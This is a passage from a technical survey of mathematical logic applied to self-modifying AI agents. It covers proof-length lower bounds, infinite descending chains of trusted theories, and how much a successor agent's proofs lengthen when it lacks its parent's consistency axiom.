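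The Goodstein example therefore mainly shows a lost theorem. A successor that reasons in PA cannot take an action that depends on all the sequences ending, but it can handle any starting number given in digits with little extra proof length. The lengthened proofs appear only for starting numbers such as the tower of 2^100 twos.

### Kruskal's theorem and a proof too long to write

Harvey Friedman's example is a single statement about finite trees, with no large number in it. Kruskal's tree theorem (1960) implies that in every infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. A tree fits inside another if one can match its vertices to vertices of the other so that the meeting point of two branches goes to the meeting point of their images. If the vertices have labels, the labels must match too.

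In *a very exciting claim 1*, Friedman (2006) describes a finite version with six labels, which he credits to a 1985 paper by Rick Smith. A few days later, in *273:Sigma01/optimal/size*, Friedman (2006) reduced the number of labels to three. The three-label version concerns sequences of trees with labels 1, 2 and 3 in which the first tree has at most one vertex, the second at most two and so on. The statement is that there is a number n such that, in any such sequence of n trees, some tree fits inside a later one.

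This is a true Σ1 sentence, so even PA proves it by naming n and checking every sequence. But Friedman shows that a much stronger theory, ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI, has no proof of it with fewer than 2^[1000] symbols, where 2^[1000] is a tower of a thousand twos. ACA0 is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same sentences about numbers as PA. BI stands for bar induction, which allows induction along any ordering with no infinite descending sequence, and Π¹₂ limits the complexity of the formulas to which it applies. ACA0 + BI has no such limit. Friedman (2006), in *271:Clarification of Smith Article*, estimates, but does not prove, that the length of a proof in ACA0 + BI is at most "a perfectly normal number like a trillion". A proof of that length would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

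The lower bound comes from the size of n. Let TREE[3] be the length of the longest sequence of this kind in which no tree fits inside a later one. With two labels, the longest sequence has only three trees: a single vertex labelled 1, then two joined vertices labelled 2, then a single vertex labelled 2. (Friedman's posting gives the length as two.) With three labels the number is so large that Friedman calls the numbers from Goodstein sequences unnoticeable beside it. His argument runs as follows:

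1. If ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI proves in at most 2^[1000] symbols that a program halts, the program halts in fewer than TREE[3] steps.
2. A program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one that works runs for more than TREE[3] steps.
3. The theory therefore has no proof of at most 2^[1000] symbols that this program halts. A proof that a suitable n exists would become such a proof with only a few more symbols, and the bound has ample room for them.

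The gap in strength between ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI and ACA0 + BI is far larger than the gap between one agent's theory and its successor's. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal that marks how far its induction reaches. For PA this is ε0, the first ordinal above every finite tower of ω's, and for PA+1 it is ε1, the next ordinal of the same kind. Getting from ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI to ACA0 + BI by adding soundness schemas would take infinitely many steps.

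ACA0 + Π¹₂-BI proves every sentence about numbers that PA+ω or any PA+n proves, and their proofs translate into it without much lengthening. Almost the same lower bound therefore applies to parents and successors that reason in these theories, and none of them could write the proof down. The example would matter for a parent that reasons in ZFC and builds a successor that reasons in PA. ZFC proves the soundness schema for PA, so the parent can approve that successor, but the parent gives up far more strength than the obstacle requires.

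A single step can produce an equally large gap if the sentence may refer to proofs. Friedman uses such a sentence to compare two theories far above PA, and his argument carries over to PA+1 and PA. A witness of a Σ1 sentence is a number that makes it true. For a number p with a short definition, such as 2^[1000], let B be the sentence "some number exceeds the smallest witness of every Σ1 sentence that PA proves in at most p symbols". B is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA+1 has a short proof of B, because it proves that these Σ1 sentences are all true and finite in number. If PA proved B in at most p symbols, B would be one of these sentences, and its smallest witness would have to exceed itself. So for p = 2^[1000], PA's shortest proof of B has more than 2^[1000] symbols.

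## Infinite descending chains of theories, from 2013

A line of agents that starts on the ladder above PA always has a last generation, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft also describes chains of theories with no last member, in which each theory's axioms refer to the next theory.

### Why the simplest infinite chain is inconsistent

The simplest chain is U₀, U₁, U₂, …, where each Uₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. The definition looks circular because there is no first theory from which to build the others. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a result, mainly due to Will Sawin, that Gödel's method of self-reference can define all the theories at once. By Löb's theorem, any two sequences that fit the same definition have the same theorems.

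Every Uₙ is inconsistent. The sequence U₁, U₂, U₃, … fits the same definition as U₀, U₁, U₂, …, so by Sawin's result Uₙ and Uₙ₊₁ have the same theorems, and PA can prove this. Any proof of a contradiction in Uₙ can therefore be turned into one in Uₙ₊₁. Since Uₙ proves Con(Uₙ₊₁), it also proves Con(Uₙ), and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Stiennon gives a shorter argument. A sequence in which every theory is inconsistent also fits the definition, and all sequences that fit it have the same theorems.

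Any repair has to avoid the conditions of a more general theorem, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. Suppose that a program lists theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all containing PA, and that PA proves the single statement "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)". Then none of the theories is consistent. To prove this, let E be the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent".

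1. Reason in PA + E, and take an n for which Tₙ is consistent.
2. Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ proves E.
3. Tₙ also contains PA. Since Tₙ is consistent, PA + E is consistent too.
4. PA + E has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves E false.
5. PA proves only true sentences, so every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

The argument works only if PA proves the statement for all n at once. A chain can avoid the argument if each theory proves the next one consistent but PA does not prove that all of them do.

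### Herreshoff's guard condition

Marcello Herreshoff's repair adds a guard condition ψ(n) to every axiom, where ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. In the soundness chain S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, Sₙ is PA plus, for every formula φ, the axiom "if ψ(n) and Sₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

For any particular n, a finite check decides ψ(n). Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and the rest of this discussion assumes it. Under that assumption the check always succeeds, so PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, and each Sₙ unconditionally proves the soundness schema for Sₙ₊₁. But "ψ(n) holds for every n" is equivalent to Con(ZFC), which PA cannot prove. PA therefore cannot show that every theory in the chain proves the next one sound, and the argument with E does not apply.

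The repair depends on the difference between proving a statement for each number separately and proving it for all numbers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether an agent's theory T could remove this difference by proving "A(n) holds for every n" whenever it proved "for every n, T proves A(n)". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) showed that no consistent theory containing PA and with axioms a program can list has this property. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a T-proof of a contradiction". T can prove that it proves every A(n), by the same two cases that gave the short proof that a long proof of finite consistency exists: either a finite check succeeds, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T had the property, it would then prove Con(T), which no consistent theory of this kind can do. So a guard condition like the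 one in the repair is possible for every theory that an agent might use.

The consistency proof for the soundness chain takes an unusual route, because it begins by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. In that case the chain would turn into part of the finite ladder above PA:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.
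2. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can verify this. All the axioms that Sₙ adds to PA begin with "if ψ(n)", so PA already proves them. Sₙ has the same theorems as PA.
3. For every smaller number, ψ holds. Sₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. The theory before it is equivalent to PA+2, and so on up to S₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
4. ZFC proves that every theory PA+n is consistent, so S₀ is consistent.
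5. ZFC has now proved "if ZFC is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
6. Now stop reasoning inside ZFC, and suppose that S₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction, so by step 5 it proves Con(ZFC). By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

Thus if ZFC is consistent, so is S₀. The consistency of the later theories follows by induction. If Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ would prove this by checking the derivation of a contradiction. Since Sₙ also proves Con(Sₙ₊₁), Sₙ would be inconsistent too.

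Logicians have a similar construction, which Łełyk and Walsh attribute to Albert Visser. Their version of his proof uses a guard condition about set theory and follows nearly the same steps.

### Why the soundness chain proves false sentences

The soundness chain is consistent, but its theories prove something false. Let D be the sentence "ψ(n) holds for every n", and add D to every theory in the chain. Sₙ + D proves ψ(n) from D, so it proves the soundness schema for Sₙ₊₁. One case of the schema is "if Sₙ₊₁ proves that D is false, then D is false". Since Sₙ + D has D as an axiom, it proves that Sₙ₊₁ does not prove that D is false, which means that Sₙ₊₁ + D is consistent. PA can carry out this reasoning for all n at once, so by the argument with E, every theory Sₙ + D is inconsistent. Every Sₙ therefore proves that D is false.

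S₀ therefore proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. It also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not encode one. These theorems do not lead to a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them. But they can all be true only in a nonstandard model, a structure that satisfies the axioms and contains extra elements larger than every ordinary number. One of these extra elements counts as the code of a contradiction.

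This would mislead agents with some kinds of goals. Suppose an agent reasoning in S₀ wants a button pressed at some time. It could plan to search for a contradiction in ZFC and press the button after finding one. S₀ proves that the search ends, so the agent's criterion allows the plan, but the button is never pressed. An agent whose goal is never to do something is in a better position, since every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory containing PA is true.

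Changing the guard condition would not remove the defect. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence contains PA and proves the next theory sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them can be true of the ordinary numbers.

The theorem follows from the button example when a program can list the sequence of theories. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence, and let agent n press the button unless Tₙ proves "some later agent presses the button".

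1. Tₙ can reason that agent n+1 either presses the button or does not. If it does not, Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n+1 presses it. By the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, an agent after n+1 does press it.
2. In both cases, some agent after n presses the button. So Tₙ proves "some later agent presses the button".
3. This holds for every n, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button.
4. Each Tₙ has therefore proved a false sentence.

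No real agent could follow this rule exactly, because it would have to search forever to confirm that no proof exists. But the derivation requires only the sentences that describe the agents, which can be constructed using Gödel's method of self-reference.

### The consistency chain

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein avoided false theorems by having each theory prove less about the next. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes the result. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it among seven short notes from a December workshop. In the consistency chain C₀, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Con(Cₙ₊₁)". As before, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so Cₙ proves Con(Cₙ₊₁).

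The consistency proof has the same steps as before, but uses a different finite sequence of theories. If ZFC were inconsistent and n were the smallest number for which ψ fails, Cₙ would have the same theorems as PA. The theory before it would be equivalent to PA + Con(PA), the one before that to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to C₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.

Every theory in the chain is also true. The only axiom of Cₙ beyond those of PA is "if ψ(n), then Con(Cₙ₊₁)". Since Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, this axiom is true, and so is everything that Cₙ proves.

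The argument that produced false theorems in the soundness chain fails here at one step. Cₙ + D proves Con(Cₙ₊₁), but the step requires Con(Cₙ₊₁ + D), meaning that Cₙ₊₁ does not prove D false. "D is false" is a Σ1 sentence, since it is the claim that some number encodes a contradiction. The consistency of Cₙ₊₁ ensures only that its Π1 theorems are true, so it does not rule out a proof that D is false.

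Fallenstein notes that such a chain can avoid relying on set theory if ψ(n) is instead the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in C₀ itself. If C₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to a theory obtained from PA by repeatedly adding a consistency statement. If PA proves only truths, all such theories are consistent. The new chain's consistency therefore follows from much weaker assumptions than the consistency of ZFC.

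Logicians had a similar result here too. According to Łełyk and Walsh, Haim Gaifman asked whether a program can list a descending sequence of this kind, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that one can, even with theories that prove only truths. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, calls the existence of infinite descending sequences folklore. He adds that all known examples rely on self-reference or other logical tricks, while the theories that mathematicians use in practice seem never to form one. An agent can still use such a chain, but its designers have to accept axioms whose only purpose is to let the chain continue.

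### Which goals the consistency chain supports

In the parent's argument, Cₙ must prove that, for every action b, the sentence "if the successor takes action b, then G" is true if Cₙ₊₁ proves it. Con(Cₙ₊₁) implies this when the sentence is Π1. According to Fallenstein, the sentence is Π1 if G is Π1 and a finite check decides whether the successor takes action b.

The second condition covers goals of the form "never do X", such as Fallenstein's example "do not destroy the world", if a bounded computation can determine what has happened by any given time. The null outcome satisfies such a goal.

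The chain does not support the goal "press the button at some time", because that sentence is Σ1. If a bounded computation can settle whether a press has happened, then a finite check decides "press the button within a million steps", so this sentence is also Π1. The chain therefore supports goals with a fixed deadline. Agents that keep postponing the press will also eventually miss the deadline and fail.

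### Equal ordinals, strictly weaker theories

Each theory in the consistency chain is strictly weaker than the one before. Whenever a parent's theory proves its successor's theory consistent, it also proves all of that theory's Π1 theorems and at least one more. In this chain, Cₙ proves the other theorems of Cₙ₊₁ too, because the only axiom that Cₙ₊₁ adds to PA, "if ψ(n+1), then Con(Cₙ₊₂)", is Π1.

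On the finite ladder, such a step also lowers the ordinal that measures how far a theory's induction reaches. It falls from ε1 to ε0 between PA+1 and PA. In the consistency chain, the ordinal can fall only finitely often. Fallenstein's argument requires only that a stronger theory never has a smaller ordinal. The ordinals of C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on then never rise, and since ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, they stay the same from some theory onwards. An agent that starts with that theory can have any number of generations of successors, all with the same ordinal.

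Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is ε0 for every theory in the chain but had not had time to check. The answer depends heavily on how a theory's ordinal is defined, which Walsh warns is hard to do precisely. One common definition uses the orderings along which the theory proves induction for an arbitrary set. Under this definition the conjecture is true, because every Cₙ is PA plus one true Π1 sentence, and a standard result shows that adding true Π1 sentences to PA does not make these orderings any longer.

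The consistency chain therefore loses a different kind of theorem from the finite ladder. PA+1 proves that every Goodstein sequence ends and PA does not. No Cₙ proves it, so no generation loses it on the way down. What a successor does lose is Π1 sentences, starting with the statement that its own theory is consistent. (An equal ordinal does not guarantee that the remaining theorems keep proofs of the same length.)

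### How much trust an infinite chain can carry

Consistency and the full soundness schema are the two ends of a scale. Logicians describe the steps between them by classifying sentences according to their quantifiers. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is some x such that every y passes a finite check", and a Π2 sentence has the form "for every x, some y passes a finite check". Raising the number by one adds one more alternation between "some" and "every".

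Łełyk and Walsh define a theory as m-consistent if adding a true Πₘ sentence to it never produces a contradiction. For the theories considered here, this is equivalent to all its Σₘ theorems being true, and also to all its Πₘ₊₁ theorems being true. 0-consistency is ordinary consistency. They call a sequence of m-consistent theories an m-sequence if each theory proves the next one m-consistent.

The results for sequences that a program can list, most of which are older than the 2025 paper, translate into kinds of goal as follows:

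| What each theory proves about the next | Sentences it can trust | Example of a goal | Can a program list such a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | Never do X | Yes (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay) |
| 1-consistency | Also Σ1 and Π2 | Do X at some time; answer every request eventually | Yes (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
| 2-consistency | Also Σ2 and Π3 | Stop doing X for good at some time | No (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
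| Full soundness schema | All | Any goal expressible in arithmetic | Not if the theories are 2-consistent |

The second row goes beyond Christiano and Fallenstein's chain. An agent in a chain of 1-consistent theories could approve a successor whose goal is to press a button at some time, with no deadline, because 1-consistency means that a proof that the button gets pressed would be correct. The guard condition in such a chain has to be more demanding than ψ(n). In Łełyk and Walsh's general construction, it requires the truth of every Σm sentence with code at most n that a much stronger theory proves with a proof whose code is also at most n. For m = 1, verifying this means finding, for each sentence, a number that makes it true, and that number may be far larger than n.

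The third row follows from the derivation with the button. There, "some later agent presses the button" means that there is a later agent k for which no number encodes a proof in Tₖ that the button gets pressed after k. This is a Σ2 sentence, and the derivation uses the soundness schema only for sentences of this form. So if each theory proves that the next one is 2-consistent, every theory still proves a false Σ2 sentence and is therefore not 2-consistent.

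Łełyk and Walsh use a different argument, which resembles the one with E. Suppose a suitable sequence exists. Its first theory is 2-consistent, so we can add true Π2 facts about the rest of the sequence to it without contradiction. The first theory also proves that the second is 2-consistent, so with these facts added, it proves that a suitable sequence exists, namely the original one without its first member. The assumption that such a sequence exists therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it must be false.

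### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether 2-sequences exist if an ordinary program doesn't have to be able to list them. The program could instead use an oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether any given program eventually stops, or an oracle one level stronger.

Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. It may say directly which sentences are axioms of the nth theory. Or it may give the number of a program that lists those axioms. In the latter case, Tₙ may prove that whichever program the formula assigns to n+1 lists an m-consistent theory, or it may prove this for the specific program without mentioning the formula. The paper's theorems are stated over weak fragments of PA, and for theories that contain PA they give the following:

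| How the formula describes the sequence | m-sequences exist | No m-sequences exist |
|---|---|---|
| It says which sentences are axioms | With a Σm formula, for every m; with a Πm−1 formula, for m ≥ 2 | With a Σm−1 formula, for m ≥ 2 |
| It gives a program, and the proof refers to the formula | With a Πm formula, for every m | With a Σm formula, for m ≥ 2 |
| It gives a program, and the proof refers to that program directly | With a formula that a finite check decides, for m = 0 and m = 1 | With a Σm formula, for m ≥ 2, if each theory proves that the formula assigns some program to the next position |

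For m = 2, a Π1 formula can therefore describe the axioms of a 2-sequence, and an oracle for the halting problem is enough to compute it. If the formula has to give programs and the proofs refer to the formula, that oracle is not enough, but the stronger one is.

These positive results are of little use to an agent. Each theory in the sequences has axioms that an ordinary program can list, but no ordinary program can produce the right description for every generation. If each agent runs a program to choose its successor's theory, and the choice depends only on the agent's own code, then a single program can reproduce the whole line of choices. By the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh, such a line of agents cannot preserve 2-consistency forever.

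A Π¹₁ sentence states that an arithmetical property holds of every set of numbers, and a theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is true. Walsh reports that there is no infinite sequence, however complicated, of Π¹₁-sound theories containing ACA0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, in which each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound. Each such theory therefore has a rank, an ordinal that measures how far a chain below it can descend. For theories that contain a somewhat stronger base than ACA0, this rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. Unlike in the consistency chain, each step down such a chain lowers this ordinal, so the chain must be finite.

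## What each generation loses in an infinite chain

An agent in the consistency chain C0, C1, C2, … can have successors forever, and from some generation on all their theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, but neither fact determines how long the successors' proofs are. The literature on tiling agents compares theories mainly by what they prove. Fallenstein measures the strength of the chain's theories by their ordinals and does not discuss proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) deals with agents that have limited memory and processing speed, but these agents write proofs about themselves and one another, not about successors with ever weaker theories. More recent work on tiling by Demski and two co-authors is about agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proof. The results below are therefore not published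 findings about agents, but are derived from the definition of the chain and theorems about proof length, mostly Pudlák's.

### The cost of one step down

To approve a successor, the agent of generation n must prove Con(Cₙ₊₁). Its theory is PA plus one axiom, "if ψ(n), then Con(Cₙ₊₁)", which we call its trust axiom. The agent must therefore first prove the guard condition ψ(n).

A program can check ψ(n) in time polynomial in the number of digits of n. Pudlák (1998) shows in *The Lengths of Proofs* that such fast checks yield short proofs, even in a fragment of PA without induction. One can write the program's run as a string of bits, and the run is correct if every small group of related bits fits one of a few permitted patterns. There are only polynomially many groups, each has a short proof, and together these proofs establish that the program rejects n. Pudlák later used the same fact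 for sentences of exactly this form, "N does not encode a T-proof of a contradiction".

In practice the added proof length is negligible. A line of agents that rewrote itself every second for a billion years would reach generation 3 × 10^16, a number with 55 binary digits. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, 55 binary digits encode a string of about nine symbols. To prove ψ(n), the agent only has to show that this string is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

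The rest of the parent's argument hardly grows either. A single formula with a variable n defines all the theories in the chain, so the step from Con(Cₙ₊₁) to trust in the successor's Π1 theorems is the same in every generation except for the number n. The length of the whole approval is a constant plus a polynomial in the number of digits of n.

This calculation does not apply to Łełyk and Walsh's chain of 1-consistent theories, because its stricter guard condition can require the agent to write down very large witnesses.

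### The gap between a parent and its successor

Cₙ has exactly the same theorems as Cₙ₊₁ + Con(Cₙ₊₁). This takes two steps to verify:

1. Cₙ proves Con(Cₙ₊₁), and therefore that every Π1 theorem of Cₙ₊₁ is true. One of these theorems is the trust axiom of Cₙ₊₁. So Cₙ proves everything that Cₙ₊₁ + Con(Cₙ₊₁) proves.
2. In the other direction, Con(Cₙ₊₁) immediately implies "if ψ(n), then Con(Cₙ₊₁)", which is the trust axiom of Cₙ.

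Each parent and its successor are therefore an instance of T + Con(T) and T, the pair covered by Friedman's and Pudlák's bounds. C0 proves Con(C1, N) in about log N symbols, by proving Con(C1) and substituting N. The shortest proof in C1 has at least some fixed power of N symbols and at most a polynomial in N. Since Con(C1, N) has only about log N symbols, C1's proof is exponentially longer than the sentence it proves, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out for theories in general.

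A successor can need a much longer proof than its parent, but not the reverse, because the parent can copy any of the successor's proofs and add one short proof of the successor's trust axiom. The gap does not shrink further down the chain. The agent of generation 1,000,001 stands in the same relation to its parent as C1 does to C0.

C1 still has a short proof of Con(C2) and, since C2 contains PA, of Con(PA). Likewise, in every later generation, each agent has short proofs of finite consistency for PA and for its successor's theory, but needs long proofs for its own theory and those of its ancestors.

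### A button that only the parent presses

Suppose a device attached to a button searches all C1-proofs of up to 2^100 symbols for a contradiction. If the device finds one, pressing the button does serious harm. Otherwise, pressing it achieves the agents' goal. The button is safe if and only if Con(C1, 2^100) is true, and both agents can prove this equivalence from how the device works.

The parent reasons in C0. It proves ψ(0), derives Con(C1), inserts 2^100 and concludes that the button is safe. The proof would probably fit on a few pages, so the parent presses the button.

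Now suppose the parent hands over to its successor before the button becomes available. The successor reasons in C1, so it needs a C1-proof of the same sentence. By the 1987 lower bound, ignoring constant factors, that proof has at least about 10^26 symbols. The successor cannot write it down, so it does nothing.

Showing the successor its parent's proof would not help. The successor can confirm that the proof is correct in C0, but the proof relies on Con(C1), which the successor cannot derive. Because T has short proofs that its long proofs of finite consistency exist, the successor can even prove in a few pages that a C1-proof of the button's safety exists, but it would still need the long proof itself to act.

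The parent's guarantee holds however long the successor's proofs are, so longer proofs cause no harm. But a successor with longer proofs misses more opportunities, so the null outcome occurs more often. The guarantee does not limit how many opportunities the successor misses.

The example depends on which theory the device searches for contradictions. If that theory were PA, every generation would press the button, because every generation has a short proof of Con(PA, 2^100).

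It also depends on a device that nobody could build, since there are about 50^(2^100) strings to check. A more realistic device is a lock that opens a dangerous store only if someone enters a C1-proof of a contradiction with at most N symbols. The lock checks only the input it receives, but an agent that relies on it needs to know that no input opens it, which is again Con(C1, N). If N is 10^12, the longest input would fill an ordinary hard disk. The 1987 lower bound on the length of a proof of Con(C1, N) is then only about 600 million symbols, which a phone could store. The linear upper bound, where it applies, is about 10^12 symbols. For locks that people could build, the proved bounds therefore leave open whether the first successor could write the proof it needs.

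### The loss over several generations

C0 can also prove the consistency of theories further down the chain. From Con(C1) it derives that the Π1 theorems of C1 are true, including Con(C2). The same argument then gives Con(C3), and so on. Each step requires one more guard condition, so the proof of Con(Cₖ) is roughly k times as long as a single step. C0 then obtains Con(Cₖ, N) by substitution.

The table compares the lengths of the shortest proofs of one fixed sentence in progressively weaker theories, as N grows.

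| Sentence | In C0 | In C1 | In C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA, N) | About log N | About log N | About log N |
| Con(C2, N) | About log N | About log N | At least a power of N, at most a polynomial |
| Con(C1, N) | About log N | At least a power of N, at most a polynomial | At least a power of N; more than any polynomial if Pudlák's conjecture is true |
| Con(C0, N) | At least a power of N, at most a polynomial | At least a power of N; more than any polynomial if Pudlák's conjecture is true | The same as in C1, as far as anyone knows |

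The lower bound for Con(C1, N) in C2 is a theorem. Any contradiction in C2 becomes a contradiction in C1 once we add a short proof of C2's trust axiom. A C2-proof of Con(C1, N) therefore gives a C2-proof of Con(C2, M) for an M only slightly smaller than N, and that proof must be at least a power of M symbols long.

Any claim that proof length must grow faster than a polynomial depends on the conjecture, which Pudlák states for all suitable theories S and T such that T proves Con(S). C1 proves Con(C2), so C2 should have no polynomial-length proofs of Con(C1, N). Later generations' proofs cannot be much shorter than C2's, since C2 can reproduce them with little extra length. But the conjecture does not imply that the required length keeps rising from C2 to C3 and C4.

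PA alone can prove Con(C1, N) by exhaustive checking, so this proof has the same length in every generation. However many rewrites separate an agent from C1, its shortest proof of Con(C1, N) is no longer than the exhaustive one.

If the conjecture is false, the losses might still accumulate. Suppose each agent could prove the finite consistency of its parent's theory in about N² symbols. The known way to combine such proofs applies each bound to the result of the previous one. C2 would then prove Con(C1, N) in about N² symbols, C3 in about N⁴, C4 in about N⁸ and C5 in about N¹⁶, which is 10⁴⁸ for N = 1,000. These are upper bounds, so shorter proofs might exist, but polynomial length at each step does not ensure a practical length after several steps.

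The second generation might also have trouble with a lock that people could easily build, such as one that accepts inputs of up to 1,000 symbols. C0 has a short proof that this lock is safe, and C1 has one whose length is polynomial in 1,000. If C2's shortest proofs grow at nearly the rate of exhaustive checking, and already do so at N = 1,000, an agent reasoning in C2 could never write the proof. This assumption is stronger than the conjecture itself.

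### Why equal ordinals do not prevent the gap

Fallenstein describes the later agents in the chain as using systems of similar mathematical strength, because their ordinals are equal. This is correct for the strength that ordinals measure. That strength is commonly measured by the set of programs a theory can prove to halt on every input. Freund and Pakhomov note that adding Π1 axioms never enlarges this set. Each Cₙ consists of PA and one true Π1 axiom, so the set is the same for every generation as for PA.

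Con(C1) states that a search for a contradiction in C1 never succeeds, and it gives no information about how long other computations take to halt. With this axiom, an agent can conclude at once that no C1-proof of up to N symbols reaches a contradiction. Without it, the agent has to build up truth definitions and apply them to proofs of that length, or check the strings one by one. The axiom can therefore make proofs enormously shorter without changing the ordinal.

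Freund and Pakhomov also consider slow Π2-reflection, a stronger principle than slow consistency. Slow consistency states that a fragment of PA is consistent, while slow Π2-reflection states that the fragment proves only true Π2 sentences. Adding slow Π2-reflection to PA lets the theory prove that a new program halts on every input, yet PA still has polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged theory's finite consistency. By contrast, PA + Con(PA) proves no new programs of this kind to halt, but if the conjecture is true, PA has no polynomial-length proofs of its finite consistency. A designer therefore cannot use ordinals to predict which sentences will need much longer proofs in a successor's theory.

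### Whether ordinary goals are affected

Every proof in C0 that does not use the trust axiom is a proof in PA, so all later generations can use it unchanged. If an agent proves in this way that a bridge will hold or that a program will not overwrite a file, its successors can prove it with no extra symbols. A loss is possible only where the parent's shortest proof uses the trust axiom. The obvious use for that axiom is to approve successors, and each generation has its own trust axiom for that purpose.

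The sentences with proved lower bounds are very different from ordinary goals. Pudlák (1998) remarks that finite consistency statements interest people who study the foundations of mathematics but are not what an ordinary mathematician would call real theorems. No known result shows that a practical safety claim has a much longer proof in C1 than in C0.

Other losses exist, because Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem guarantees an enormous speed-up for some theorems of the form "Con(C1) or χ". The argument still works if χ must be Π1, since no program can decide which Π1 sentences follow from C1 and the negation of Con(C1). Agents in the chain can therefore use some of the affected sentences as goals. But such a goal would mention the consistency of the agent's own theory, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose one.

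The lack of known practical examples is only weak evidence that none exist. Logicians have almost no methods for proving that an ordinary statement lacks a short proof in a strong theory. Pudlák imagines that someone shows that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ordinary set theory. Even then, adding the consistency of set theory as an axiom could make a short proof possible, and nobody knows how to rule this out. Similarly, Con(C1) might shorten the proof of some ordinary safety claim without anyone being able to show that the claim has no equally short proof in C1.

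A positive result is available for agents with a weaker base theory. Bounded arithmetic is a family of theories that, unlike PA, allow induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. One can build the consistency chain on such a theory instead of PA. Let T be the successor's theory in that chain, and suppose that the parent has proved a law of the form "every input x passes test θ", where θ is a fast test. (For a safety law, x could be a complete record of events up to some time.) A proof in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) then applies:

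1. The parent's theory is equivalent to T + Con(T), so T proves "if Con(T), then every input passes θ".
2. By a theorem of Rohit Parikh's about bounded arithmetic, inputs of at most n digits require only a limited amount of consistency. There is a polynomial p for which T proves "if Con(T, p(n)), then every input of at most n digits passes θ".
3. T has a proof of Con(T, p(n)) whose length is polynomial in n.
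4. So T has a polynomial-length proof that every input of at most n digits passes θ.

The first successor may be unable to prove the law for all inputs, but it can prove the law up to any given input length with a proof of polynomial length. This holds for any law that can be tested quickly, whether or not the law mentions consistency. The second step fails for PA, where the required amount of consistency may grow as fast as any function that PA proves has a value for every input. An agent that uses PA can still test all inputs of at most n digits one by one, but the resulting proof is exponentially long in n.

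Even in bounded arithmetic, the argument covers only one generation. In the third step, a grandchild would need finite consistency for its parent's theory, which has no polynomial-length proofs if Pudlák's conjecture is true.

The missing axiom also matters in a more ordinary situation, when agents of the same generation cooperate. Suppose a parent builds two successors, A and B, which both reason in C1. The parent knows Con(C1), so it can accept, without seeing the proof, any Π1 result that either of them announces. A lacks this axiom, so it cannot accept B's results this way. If B sends its proof, A can check and reuse it, which takes about as many steps as the proof has.

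If B sends only its conclusions, A can instead prove Con(C1, N) once, with a proof whose length is polynomial in N. Suppose B then announces that every x passes some test, and A knows that B's proof has at most m symbols. If some x failed the test, a proof of the failure together with B's proof would give a contradiction in C1. A can therefore rule out every counterexample for which this contradiction would have at most N symbols. A can't rule out larger counterexamples, so it can use B's result for a goal with a fixed deadline, but not for one that must hold forever.

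## Parametric theories, 2012 to 2015: one theory and a shrinking horizon

In the consistency chain, a successor loses some of its parent's short proofs because it lacks its parent's trust axiom. In 2012, Benja Fallenstein proposed a design, called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory, so no axiom is lost. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included it in their 2013 draft. The shared theory contains a number κ whose value no axiom fixes, and each agent trusts its successor's proofs only after lowering κ by 1.

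The theory, Tκ, consists of PA, the additional symbol κ, and one axiom for each formula φ(κ):

> If κ is above 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

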